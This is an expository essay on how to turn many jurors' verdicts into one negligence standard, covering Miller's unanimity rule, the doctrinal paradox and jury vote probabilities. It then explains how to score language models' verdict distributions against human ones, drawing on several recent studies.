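A developer's survey produces many individual verdicts, but the law refers to a single reasonable person. The developer can combine the verdicts by following the majority, which works for a case considered alone but can go wrong when the same people judge several possible acts.

Suppose the shop is so short of staff that it can respond to the spill in only four ways, and three jurors judge each one.

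| Response | Ruth | Dan | Mei | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put out a warning cone and mop later | Reasonable | Negligent | Negligent | Negligent |
| Ask a customer to stand guard | Negligent | Reasonable | Negligent | Negligent |
| Mop at once but leave the floor damp | Negligent | Negligent | Reasonable | Negligent |
| Do nothing for an hour | Negligent | Negligent | Negligent | Negligent |

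Every juror thinks at least one of the shop's options was reasonable, but a majority of jurors finds each option unreasonable. Majority voting therefore produces a standard that no shop could meet, even though no individual juror holds that standard.

### Rubinstein's impossibility result and Miller's union rule

The economist Ariel Rubinstein was the first to ask whether the reasonable man can be derived from the views of actual people. According to Miller, in *The "Reasonable Man" and other legal standards*, Rubinstein used axioms, or properties that a fair method of combining views should have. He showed that any method that satisfies them all is dictatorial, meaning one person's view always prevails.

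Alan Miller, who works on law and economics, started from a different understanding of the reasonable man and found a method that works. Under his union rule, an act is reasonable if at least one person considers it reasonable, so a jury must be unanimous to find negligence. In the table, only the hour of doing nothing is unreasonable under this rule.

Miller (2013), in *Community Standards*, gives a fuller version, written for obscenity law, where the same method is called the unanimity rule. Translated to negligence, let Sᵢ be the set of acts that juror i finds negligent, and let f be the method that turns the n jurors' sets into one set for the community. Neither a juror nor the community may condemn every possible act. Miller wants f to satisfy four axioms:

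- Homogeneity: if all jurors have the same standard, it is also the community's. If S₁ = … = Sₙ, then f(S₁, …, Sₙ) = S₁.
- Responsiveness: if no juror becomes stricter about any act, neither does the community. If Sᵢ′ ⊆ Sᵢ for every i, then f(S₁′, …, Sₙ′) ⊆ f(S₁, …, Sₙ).
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which juror holds which standard. For any reordering π of the jurors, f(S_π(1), …, S_π(n)) = f(S₁, …, Sₙ).
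- Neutrality: if every juror swaps her verdicts on two acts, the community's verdicts on them swap too. For any relabelling φ of the acts, f(φS₁, …, φSₙ) = φf(S₁, …, Sₙ).

The theorem is that these axioms force

f(S₁, …, Sₙ) = S₁ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ,

so the community condemns only what every juror condemns. With a finite list of acts, this holds as long as each juror accepts at least as many acts as there are jurors. Miller, in *The Problem of Obscenity*, removes that exception by assuming infinitely many acts.

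The table can illustrate the proof if each row stands for a large group of acts and the first three groups are the same size. All three jurors condemn the hour of doing nothing. If each juror came to accept everything that any of them now accepts, they would share one standard that still condemned the hour's delay. The community would then condemn it too, by homogeneity. Returning to the jurors' original, stricter views cannot make the community more lenient, so the community must also condemn the delay under those views.

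If the jurors swap their verdicts in the first two rows, on the cone and the guard, and Ruth and Dan then swap standards, the table is unchanged. Neutrality and anonymity therefore require the same verdict on both responses, and the same reasoning covers the damp floor. The community can't condemn all three, because that would condemn everything, so it must accept them all. If the jurors had been more tolerant to begin with, responsiveness would still require the community to accept every act that at least one of them accepted.

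Miller shows that a natural compromise violates responsiveness. The compromise follows the majority unless the majority would condemn every response, in which case it falls back on requiring unanimity to condemn. In the table, the fallback applies at first, so the cone, the guard and the damp floor all count as reasonable. Suppose Ruth then decides that asking a customer to stand guard is fine as well. A majority now accepts that response, so the fallback no longer applies, and the cone and the damp floor become negligent although nobody has become stricter.

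### When acts lie on a scale

Neutrality is the easiest axiom to doubt in negligence cases. It makes sense for novels, which nobody can rank objectively from least to most obscene, but a ten-minute delay in mopping a floor is plainly worse than a five-minute one. In *The Limits of Tolerance*, Miller (2024) weakens the axiom for acts that can be ordered on a single scale, such as driving speeds, and gets a much less drastic result.

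Each person now accepts a range. In Miller's example, three people accept 1 to 6, 2 to 3 and 4 to 5, respectively. A majority accepts anything between 2 and 3 or between 4 and 5 but nothing from 3 to 4, which makes no sense as a standard. Miller's endpoint rules avoid this by combining the lower limits and the upper limits separately. One of these rules, the median rule, takes the middle lower limit and the middle upper limit, which gives 2 to 5.

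Nobody objects to a shop mopping up a spill too soon, so the standard only has to set a maximum delay. If three jurors would allow 5, 8 and 20 minutes, the median is 8, and the shop's ten-minute delay was negligent. The average is 11, so the delay would be acceptable if the average set the limit. But the strictest juror could then reverse the verdict by claiming to allow no delay at all, which would lower the average to about 9. The median would still be 8. Miller proves that, under certain assumptions about what people want, endpoint rules in general give them no such reason to misstate their views.

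The axioms still don't determine how tolerant the standard should be. Forty of the hundred jurors would allow at least ten minutes. Any endpoint rule that uses one of the forty highest limits excuses the shop, but the median rule condemns it. All these rules satisfy the axioms, so choosing among them requires some other basis.

Real spills differ in more than time. One juror might think eight minutes in a crowded aisle worse than twelve in an empty one, and another might think the reverse. Majority verdicts stay consistent if people rank acts in the same order and disagree only about where to draw the line. In the research on punitive damages, people largely agreed on how to rank companies' conduct by outrage, which is some reason for optimism. Nobody seems to have tested whether that holds for ordinary carelessness.

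### Are empirical definitions of reasonableness impossible?

Miller and Perry (2012), in *The Reasonable Person*, use this kind of reasoning to argue that the law cannot define reasonableness by what a community does or believes. They call such definitions "logically unacceptable", while definitions based on an ethical principle merely raise practical problems that lawyers can partly overcome. They don't say which principle is best. With Miller's theorem filled in, the argument runs as follows:

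1. An empirical definition takes its content from the people in a community.
2. Those people disagree, so the definition needs a method for combining their views.
3. An acceptable method must satisfy the four axioms.
4. Only the unanimity rule does.
5. In a large and varied community, almost nobody would ever be negligent under that rule.
6. The law should therefore define reasonableness by a principle.

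The fifth step is hard to dispute. Even if 99 per cent of people condemned an act, a random sample of 1,000 would condemn it unanimously only about once in 23,000 tries. Under the unanimity rule, a developer's standard would also become more lenient each time she enlarged the survey. American law handles disagreement differently. Jaeger notes in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* that the leading restatement of accident law gives the question to a jury when reasonable minds can differ about whether someone took enough care. The union rule would instead treat that disagreement as a reason to acquit the shop.

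The third step is weaker because it depends on neutrality. When acts have an agreed order, the median rule gives a usable standard drawn entirely from people's views. The first two steps also fit some empirical definitions better than others. If the standard is the average time that shops take to clean up a spill, a researcher can measure it without combining opinions about what is permissible. Someone must still give a normative explanation of why the average should be the limit.

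Tobia's hybrid account, on which reasonableness mixes what people do with what they should do, partly withstands this argument. It already includes an "ought", so its supporters can agree that facts alone do not fix the standard. But it describes how one person reaches a judgment and leaves open how to combine the judgments of people who weigh the two differently. If the account is meant to yield one standard for a whole community, it needs a rule for combining those judgments, and Miller's axioms apply to that rule too.

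In reporting his experiments on common practice, Jaeger argued against Miller and Perry that the standard is, and should be, partly empirical. Their positions are closer than they sound, because Miller and Perry deny that facts about a community can define reasonableness, while Jaeger claims that such facts should inform judgments of it. A juror can treat common practice as evidence of what is feasible without treating it as the definition of due care.

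Even if a legislature chose a principle, such as Learned Hand's cost-benefit formula, jurors might not follow it. Jaeger tested the formula again in five newer experiments with 1,046 participants. This time cost mattered, and participants judged defendants more negligent when the precaution was worth its cost. But they also gave the risk, and especially its probability, more weight than the formula allows, even when they were told exactly what the cost-benefit analysis recommended.

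In *Good Faith Performance*, Miller and Perry extend the argument to contracts. They find that the main accounts of good faith all rely on community standards, which they divide into common views of morality and common practice, and they conclude that every such definition is "either theoretically unsound or impractical". Their argument concerns fair dealing more than honesty. Jurors don't need a community standard to disagree about whether a shop owner believed what she told a customer about refunds, because that question is about one person's mind.

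None of these results rules out a reference distribution. A developer can record that 60 per cent found negligence and 40 per cent did not, which preserves both views without combining them. But if she trains a model to give the majority's verdict in every case, an AI agent running the short-staffed shop could be left with no acceptable way to deal with the spill, as in the first table.

### Majorities on each element against the majority on the verdict

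Negligence has several elements, and majorities can conflict even in a single case. A customer must show that the shop owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused her injury. Suppose she slipped just inside a stockroom marked "staff only", wearing a shoe with a loose heel. Ruth blames the heel for the fall, Dan thinks the delay was acceptable, and Mei thinks the shop owed nothing to someone who ignored the sign.

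| Juror | Duty | Breach | Cause | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dan | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mei | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The shop is liable if the vote is on each element, but is unanimously cleared if the vote is on the outcome. Kornhauser and Sager call this the doctrinal paradox in *The Many as One*. In their example, three judges decide a contract claim that requires both a valid contract and a breach. One judge finds both, one finds only a breach, and one finds only a contract, so each element wins two votes to one but the claim loses two to one. In American negligence trials the judge usually decides whether there was a duty, but a jury could still split in this way over breach and cause.

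When a group's vote on the outcome conflicts with its votes on the reasons, it has to decide which should count. Kornhauser and Sager (1986) had already distinguished between combining preferences and combining judgments. If two of three friends want to eat at a bistro, one for the food and one because it is nearby, the group should go there whatever their reasons. Jurors are making judgments, which can be right or wrong by a standard outside themselves, so their reasons may matter more. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that a group's shared reasons should prevail, because a group may impose a burden on its members only on grounds it has accepted together. Kornhauser and Sager answer that consistency cannot justify this preference, because in a paradoxical case the group can be consistent about its reasons or its outcomes, but not both.

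Miller's unanimity rule avoids the paradox. If the community finds an element only when every juror finds it, the community finds no element in the stockroom case, which matches the verdict. Miller proves that when one issue is the combination of two others and the community decides each issue separately, the unanimity rule follows from homogeneity and anonymity alone. The rule still has the same drawback as before, because one dissenter on any element is enough to clear the shop.

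The paradox means that survey answers about elements can't replace answers about liability. If 67 per cent of people find each of three elements, the share who find all three could be anything from 1 to 67 per cent. Multiplying the shares gives 30 per cent, but that assumes people's answers on each element are independent of their answers on the others. A researcher who asks only whether the shop took reasonable care has measured breach, so she shouldn't use the result to predict how often customers would win.

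### From 60 per cent of jurors to a jury of twelve

Even a single yes-or-no question gives different targets for jurors and for juries. Suppose that each of 12 jurors independently has a 0.6 probability of finding the shop negligent. The probability that exactly k of them do so on the first ballot is

C(12, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹²⁻ᵏ,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors from 12. The probability of 12 votes for negligence is 0.6¹², or 0.2 per cent. Adding up the terms from 7 to 12 gives a 66.5 per cent chance of a majority for negligence. The remaining first ballots are tied (17.7 per cent) or have a majority for the shop (15.8 per cent).

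The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of agreement, including nine votes, which is enough for a civil verdict in California.

| Jurors who would find negligence | At least 7 of 12 | At least 9 of 12 | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38.7% | 7.3% | 0.02% |
| 60% | 66.5% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 98.1% | 79.5% | 6.9% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 97.4% | 28.2% |

A majority vote exaggerates whichever view is more common, and requiring unanimity almost eliminates findings of negligence unless agreement is very high. Smaller juries reach unanimity more often. If each juror independently has a 60 per cent chance of finding negligence, a jury of six will do so unanimously 4.7 per cent of the time, more than 20 times as often as a jury of 12. A model calibrated to jurors should therefore answer "negligent" 60 per cent of the time in such a case, but the right figure for juries depends on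 their size and how many votes they need.

These figures are for first ballots by independent jurors, but real jurors are not independent even before they talk. They come from the same area, are screened by the same lawyers, and see the same witnesses and lawyers at trial. Suppose the 60 per cent is an average over two equally common kinds of trial. In one, a persuasive witness for the customer leads 80 per cent of jurors to find negligence, and in the other a poor witness leads only 40 per cent to do so. Across both kinds of trial, the chance of a unanimous first ballot for negligence rises from 0.2 to 3.4 per cent, while the chance of at least seven votes for negligence falls from 66.5 to 56.9 per cent. A survey that reported only the share of individual jurors finding negligence could not reveal this difference, because that share averages 60 per cent either way.

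Discussion then makes the jurors' votes much more dependent on one another, since the first-ballot majority usually wins and most dissenters go along with it. By the final ballot, 12 votes for negligence may include four or five from jurors who began on the other side. A developer with 1,200 final votes from 100 juries therefore has much closer to 100 independent observations than to 1,200.

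## Scoring a model against a distribution of human judgments

Once a developer has decided whose verdicts count, and whether to count jurors or juries, she can compare a model's verdicts with theirs. She picks cases, measures how people divide over each one, gets a comparable distribution from the model and calculates the distance between the two distributions. She also needs to know how far apart two groups of people would be on the same cases, because even a perfect model would not match a survey exactly.

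### Choosing cases and measuring the human shares

The choice of cases affects which models look good. If every case divides people almost evenly, a model that always answers close to 50/50 will score well whatever the facts. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out this weakness in common distance measures. A test should therefore include cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as the shop that leaves a spill for three hours. Pairs of cases that differ in one fact also help, because they can show that a model responds to that fact exactly as people do, even if it is 10 points too severe on both versions.

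Asking too few people can make an accurate model look inaccurate. Suppose 60 per cent of the public would find the shop negligent, and a model predicts exactly that share. If the researcher asks only four people about the spill, the model's prediction will differ from the share in the sample by about 21 points on average, compared with about four points if the researcher asks 100. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reduces this problem by estimating the human shares from every respondent in two large surveys, although it runs the models on only about 100 sampled respondents per question.

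### Four ways to obtain a model's distribution

The most direct method is to ask the model the same question many times, in separate conversations, and count the answers. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked each of 26 models every question 20 times. For a verdict that splits 60/40, 20 answers would give a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

Collecting more answers from a model narrows the margin of error but does not correct the model's errors. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, imagine a view that 45 per cent of people hold and a model expresses 50 per cent of the time. A standard 95 per cent interval based on 100 model answers would contain the human share 81 per cent of the time. With 1,000 answers, it would do so only 11 per cent of the time, because the interval narrows around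 the model's share, not the human one.

The results also depend on temperature, the setting that controls randomness. A model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each with some probability. If token i has probability pᵢ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to

pᵢ^(1/T).

Suppose a model has a 90 per cent probability of answering "negligent" at a temperature of 1. The probability rises to 99 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 75 per cent at 2. Near zero, the model gives its more likely verdict every time. This model would need a temperature of about 5.4 to match the human figure of 60 per cent, but commercial services usually allow no more than 2.

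Jo (2026) notes in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* that temperature also can't change which answer is most likely. If a model favors the shop where most people favor the customer, a higher temperature only moves it towards an even split. Jo tested a small Llama model on American opinion surveys. Choosing the best single temperature for all questions reduced the average distance between its answers and the human ones from 0.22 to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires already knowing the human answers.

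Where a developer makes token probabilities available, researchers can read them instead of sampling. They offer the verdicts as options A and B and record the probability of each letter. This takes one query and has no sampling error. However, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research showing that the most likely first token often differs from the answer a model goes on to write, and that answers depend strongly on the order and labels of the options. Researchers can swap the options and average the results. But Hou and Wang point out that if the people in the survey all saw the options in one fixed order, averaging over orders gives the model a different task from theirs.

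Token probabilities are harder to use for amounts. When an answer has several tokens, researchers must multiply together the probabilities of each token given the ones before it. They must also add up the probabilities of the different ways of writing the same answer, such as "15 minutes", "fifteen minutes" and "a quarter of an hour".

A third method is to ask the model to state the shares: "Of 100 jurors, how many would find the shop negligent?" This tests the model's forecasts, while sampling and token probabilities test its own verdicts. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared stated shares with token probabilities on questions from the World Values Survey, asking models to predict the opinions of particular countries. Averaged over three models, the answer with the largest stated share differed from the model's most likely answer on 37 per cent of questions. A model that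 forecasts jurors well could therefore decide cases differently from them.

Stated shares also tend to be too even. Liu and colleagues measured entropy on a scale from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 1, when people split evenly over all the options. Across six models and three sets of questions, average entropy was 0.85 for stated shares, 0.75 for people and 0.32 for token probabilities. Evenly spread shares can match a population by accident. One model's stated shares, given without reference to any country, were closer to Mongolians' answers than to those of all but one of 65 other populations, apparently because Mongolians' answers were also spread almost evenly.

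Finally, researchers can assign the model personas, such as a retired cashier or a young lawyer, and combine the answers. They can count one verdict per persona or, as *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) does in its main method, have each persona state probabilities and average them. Personas can encourage stereotyping. When Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked models to answer as Democrats, the simulated Democrats were "very unlikely" to read a given book 13 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for real Democrats.

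Stereotyping is a particular risk for negligence because people's backgrounds only weakly predict their verdicts. In the mock trial about the plasterer, 55 per cent of women and 47 per cent of men found for him. A model that gave every persona the more common verdict for its sex would have all the women find for him and all the men find against him. With equal numbers of women and men, 50 per cent of the personas would find for him, one point below the real figure of 51, even though the model would be off by more than 40 points for each sex.

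The mix of personas can also hide errors. Hou and Wang construct an example with two equally large groups, where 30 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second hold some view, so the true total is 50 per cent. A model overstates both groups' figures by 10 points, but its total is only 52 per cent because 70 per cent of its personas come from the first group. Correcting the mix would raise the total to 60 per cent and make the model look worse, although its answers for each group would not change.

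### How much the method matters

Meister and colleagues compared several methods on the same models, which are now old. The questions came from American and international opinion surveys and a new survey about books. They had each model write 30 answers in a single reply instead of sampling answers in separate conversations. The table gives the average total variation from the human answers, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match.

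| Model | Stated shares | 30 answers in one reply | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |

Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.363, which is better than the token probabilities did. Some of the 30-answer method's error comes from its small sample, since even 30 answers drawn from the true human distribution would be off by 0.115 on average. Missing information about public opinion doesn't fully explain the poor token probabilities. When Meister and colleagues gave a model the rate at which a biased coin landed heads, its token probabilities for heads and tails were still badly wrong, but the shares it stated and the sequences it wrote were much closer.

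Meister and colleagues also asked people to guess how various groups had answered the American surveys and the book survey. The guesses were off by 0.250 on average, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated shares. They consider beating these guesses a weak achievement, because nobody would base social science on people's guesses about one another.

Later work mostly agrees that models are more accurate when they state the shares than when researchers sample their answers. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same tendency across nine tasks, but models trained on behavioral data tended to do better when sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when it stated the shares. Hou and Wang describe a comparison of eight methods for generating answers, in which restricting the model's output to the permitted options worked best on political questions.

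The choice of model can matter more than the wording of the prompt. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine models how likely travelers were to choose each of 300 airports. Changing the size of the Llama model affected the answers more than changing the traveler or the season did. A good score for one model is therefore weak evidence that its next version will also score well.

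A developer should test the output she plans to use. If she will show customers the model's estimate of how jurors would divide, she should score the proportions it outputs. If the model will decide complaints itself, she should sample its decisions, using the same temperature and instructions as in deployment.

### Measuring the distance

Suppose 60 per cent of people find the shop negligent, and three models split their verdicts 60/40, 100/0 and 40/60. Majority accuracy asks only whether a model's more common verdict is also the more common one among people. The first two models pass and the third fails. Total variation puts the third ahead of the second. If P(y) is the share of people who give answer y and Q(y) is the model's share,

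TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

which is 0 for the first model, 0.4 for the second and 0.2 for the third. For a yes-or-no verdict, it is simply the gap between the two percentages.

Cross-entropy penalizes a model for giving low probability to answers that people choose:

CE(P, Q) = −Σ P(y) log₂ Q(y).

Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probability for each answer equals the share of people who gave it. That minimum is the entropy of the human answers, which is above zero whenever people disagree. A model that gives zero probability to any answer people chose gets an infinite score.

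Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinite scores by comparing both distributions with their midpoint, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(y) log₂ [P(y)/M(y)] + ½ Σ Q(y) log₂ [Q(y)/M(y)].

With base-2 logarithms, Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1. Some papers, including *SHALA-LLM* (2026), report its square root, called Jensen-Shannon distance. A divergence of 0.03 is a distance of about 0.17, so readers need to know which one a paper uses.

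| Model's split | Majority verdict | Total variation | Cross-entropy | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | Right | 0 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 100/0 | Right | 0.4 | Infinite | 0.24 |
| 40/60 | Wrong | 0.2 | 1.09 | 0.03 |

Which of the last two models is better depends on what it is used for. The 100/0 model gives the verdict most people would give but shows none of their disagreement. The 40/60 model usually gives the minority's verdict, yet its entropy exactly matches the human entropy, so a test that compared only the amount of disagreement would give it a perfect score. Reporting the majority verdict alongside the distance reveals both faults.

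Some datasets have only one human verdict per case. Hou and Wang show that a quadratic score still works, on average over many cases. For each verdict, the researcher adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the person's choice, counting the chosen answer as 1 and the other as 0. The three models would average 0.48, 0.80 and 0.56, so the 60/40 model has the best (lowest) score. Total variation fails here because its averages against single verdicts are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.52, which give the overconfident 100/0 model the best score.

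None of these measures takes account of the order of answers. If every juror would allow the shop 10 minutes, a model that answers 12 and a model that answers 60 both have a total variation of 1, the worst possible. Wasserstein distance is the average distance that answers must move to turn one distribution into the other, so it gives 2 minutes for the first model and 50 for the second. For ratings one step apart, it is

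W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|,

where F(k) is the share of answers at or below rating k. For equal numbers of amounts, a researcher can sort both lists and average the gaps. If three jurors allow 5, 8 and 20 minutes and a model answers 8 every time, the gaps are 3, 0 and 12, which average 5 minutes, although the medians match exactly.

Total variation therefore suits verdicts, and Wasserstein distance suits ratings and amounts. For ratings, it treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 6 to 7. For money, a single $50 million award can outweigh all the other answers, so researchers may prefer to compare logarithms. Trimming extreme answers, as Patel and colleagues did, also limits their influence but removes some of the variation in human judgments. Amounts should also be tested separately, because *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that models reproduced fairly well how people's purchases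 changed between conditions but missed the variability and extremes in how much people bought.

A model's predicted distribution can be close to the human one and still miss an answer entirely. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people split 70, 20 and 10 per cent across three answers, and a model predicts 70, 30 and 0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model assigns zero probability to an answer that one person in ten gave.

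### Why ordinary calibration error misleads

Machine-learning researchers usually measure calibration by grouping cases by the model's confidence and checking how often the model is right in each group. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. This works for rain forecasts, which can be checked against whether it rained. For contested judgments, researchers often count the majority's answer as correct, which loses the difference between a 60/40 split and a 95/5 split.

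Suppose a test has 100 cases, and people split 60/40 for negligence in each one. If the majority's verdict counts as correct, a model that answers 60/40 is right every time but only 60 per cent confident, so its calibration error is 0.4, while a model that answers 100/0 has an error of zero.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, demonstrated the problem on about 1,500 sentence pairs, for each of which 100 people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. A hypothetical model that perfectly predicted the share of people giving each answer had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an early language model. Adjusting RoBERTa's temperature cut its calibration error to 0.03, but its average total variation distance from the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The adjusted model made fewer very large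 errors but also fewer nearly perfect predictions.

Baan and colleagues recommend measuring the distance for each case and looking at how the errors are distributed. Another remedy is to keep the groups but compare the model's probabilities with the shares of human votes instead of the majority's answer. That would remove the penalty for correctly predicting a 60/40 split, but errors in opposite directions could still cancel out within a group.

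### The 2025 shared task on disagreement

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task in which 15 research teams, using the same data, predicted how annotators had divided over sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence followed from another. Earlier editions had scored predictions with cross-entropy, but later research found that it behaved counterintuitively. The organizers replaced it with Wasserstein distance for ratings and Manhattan distance (twice the total variation) for categories.

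The best system had an average distance of 0.42 on irony, compared with 0.52 for a baseline that always predicted the most common distribution in the training data. On sarcasm, it had 0.75, compared with 1.17 for the baseline. The two measures have different scales, so comparing these scores can't establish whether irony was easier than sarcasm.

The three highest-ranked systems all predicted each annotator's answer and then combined the predictions. Examples of an annotator's earlier answers greatly helped the winning system. Demographic details made almost no difference to it, though they helped some smaller models. This fits the evidence that jurors' backgrounds reveal little about their verdicts. But every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, and in two of the four datasets the same four people judged every item. A developer forecasting the verdict of a new jury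 would not have the jurors' earlier verdicts to learn from.

### Comparing the model with a second group of people

A model's distance from human judgments is hard to interpret without knowing how much the humans differ among themselves. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compared models' labels with those of human annotators. On detailed categories, the total variation distance between a combination of models and the humans was 0.49, only slightly more than the 0.45 between two halves of the human annotations. On broader categories, the models' distance was 0.32, clearly worse than the 0.19 between the human halves.

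Researchers can build such a baseline by repeatedly splitting their respondents into random halves and measuring the distance between the halves. That distance depends on how many people are in each half. If the true split over the spill is 60/40, two groups of 100 will differ by about 0.055 on average, and two groups of 10 by about 0.17. A mediocre model could match the second figure, so researchers who claim that a model is "as close as people are to each other" should also report the group size.

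A model that matches the baseline for large groups may still have room to improve. A model that answered exactly 60/40 would be only about 0.04 from a group of 100 people, because only the human judgments have sampling error.

Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 human votes on each sentence pair and compared them with the full 100. Two such draws produced almost identical patterns of error, while RoBERTa made many more large errors. The 20 votes were part of the 100, so the baseline human error is nearly a fifth smaller than it would be with separate groups.

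### Errors that cancel across cases

Matching the overall share of negligence verdicts is much easier than matching the share in each case. Suppose a test has equal numbers of two kinds of spill, and 90 per cent of people find negligence in one kind and 30 per cent in the other, so the overall share is 60 per cent. A model that finds negligence 60 per cent of the time in every case matches the overall share but is off by 30 points on each kind of spill. A model that reversed the two figures would also match the overall share, but would be off by 60 points on each.

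Researchers should therefore calculate the distance within each case before averaging, and do the same for any group they claim to represent. The average can still conceal a few serious failures. Hou and Wang describe intervals that contain the human share 99 per cent of the time for nine tasks in ten but only 59 per cent of the time for the rest, which averages to 95 per cent.

A model can also match the share of people who give each answer to every question but misrepresent how individuals combine their answers. The share of jurors who find each element of negligence doesn't determine the share who find all of them. If a model answers about each element in a separate conversation, with no persona or memory to connect the answers, it could score perfectly on every element and still find liability much more or less often than jurors do. To test how often it finds liability, researchers need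 to ask people and the model about all the elements together, or about liability itself.

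## How models compare with lay people

Patel and colleagues tested whether language models share people's sense of what is reasonable by asking both for amounts. They used Tobia's 13 legal questions and 12 of their own, such as how long a police traffic stop should last. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, an online survey platform. About half judged the reasonable amount for each question, and the rest judged the ideal amount. The 26 models came from Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI. Each model gave a reasonable amount for every question 20 times, at a temperature of 1.

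### Spread, shape and direction

Patel and colleagues ran three tests on each question. The test of spread compares how far human and model answers typically fall from their own group's median. The test of shape measures the largest gap between the share of human answers and the share of model answers that fall below the same amount. The test of direction estimates how often a randomly chosen model answer would exceed a randomly chosen human one. Models differed significantly from people in spread on 20 questions, in shape on 23 and in direction on 19. Only the questions about delays to a building project and inappropriate comments by a coworker showed no significant difference on any test.

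Many of these differences are modest. On 15 of the 19 questions with a significant difference in direction, a randomly chosen model answer would exceed a randomly chosen human answer between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. The tests can detect small gaps because each question has more than 200 human answers and usually about 500 model answers. They also treat all the model answers as independent, although 20 answers from one model are more like repeated verdicts from one juror than verdicts from 20 jurors.

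The next table gives results for five questions. The typical deviation is the distance from the median within which half of the answers fall.

| Question | People's median | Models' median | People's typical deviation | Models' typical deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop (minutes) | 12 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Car maker's profits spent on extra safety (%) | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Chance that a polluter will pollute again (%) | 50 | 30 | 25 | 10 |
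| Wait before a criminal trial (weeks) | 6 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal (days) | 10 | 90 | 8 | 60 |

Models' answers varied least on how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, and were almost always 24 hours. Patel and colleagues say the models treat a legal standard like a rule here. The median American in Tobia's international survey also said 24 hours, so the models seem to reproduce the typical answer but not the disagreement around it. They may be repeating an actual rule, since California law presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice. Patel and colleagues think it unlikely that models learned answers to such questions directly from their training data, but that seems less certain for this question than for most.

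The same doubt applies to detention. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, and the models' median was also 90 days. Patel and colleagues instead count the long detention period, along with longer traffic stops and longer waits for trial, as signs that the models' answers favor the government. But the models also set a lower price than people did for a permit to demonstrate in a public park, which favors the demonstrators.

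The evidence that models favor corporations is similarly mixed. Models gave lower figures than people did for how much car makers should spend on safety, and higher ones for how long employers could restrict former employees (12 months, compared with 6). But they also tended to give lower figures for the acceptable number of data breaches at technology companies. Patel and colleagues read the 30 per cent figure for repeat pollution as trust in companies, but since the model was asked for a "reasonable" likelihood, the figure might instead reflect a lower tolerance for pollution. Patel and colleagues call these findings preliminary. Their overall impression is that no median or mean was "wildly divergent" from the human one, which is hard to reconcile with a ninefold gap on detention.

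### Spread within one model and between models

The detention answers are also an exception to the general pattern of uniformity. Patel and colleagues give typical deviations for 22 questions. The models' deviation was smaller than people's on 13, equal on four and larger on five: detention, warrantless GPS tracking, attorneys' fees, false odometer readings and time to reflect on a risky business offer. All of these except attorneys' fees are among the 20 questions with a significant difference in spread, so that total includes some questions on which models appear to disagree more than people do.

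Patel and colleagues pooled the answers from all 26 models, so two kinds of variation are mixed together. If each model gives the same number of answers,

total variance = average variance within a model + variance of the models' averages.

The table's pooled median of 90 days and typical deviation of 60 could reflect disagreement between models or inconsistency within each one. Both figures would result if 13 models always allowed 30 days of detention and the other 13 always allowed 150, or if every model gave each of those answers half the time. Someone who asked one model repeatedly would get the same answer every time in the first case, but an unpredictable one in the second. Patel and colleagues don't report the two kinds of variation separately, so their results can't show which case is closer to the truth.

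Pooling causes less trouble when the total spread is small, because variation within each model and variation between models must then both be small. The answers about a landlord's notice are therefore good evidence that each model answers consistently and that different models agree. A wide pooled spread depends on which models the researchers chose. Six of the 26 models were versions of Claude and two were versions of Grok, and all 26 date from 2024 or 2025.

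Patel and colleagues told the models to give a number without any reasoning, which makes the answers easy to compare. But people who consult a model usually see an explanation, and a model that first considered the circumstances might give a different amount. The human participants didn't reason at length either, finishing the whole survey in under seven minutes on average.

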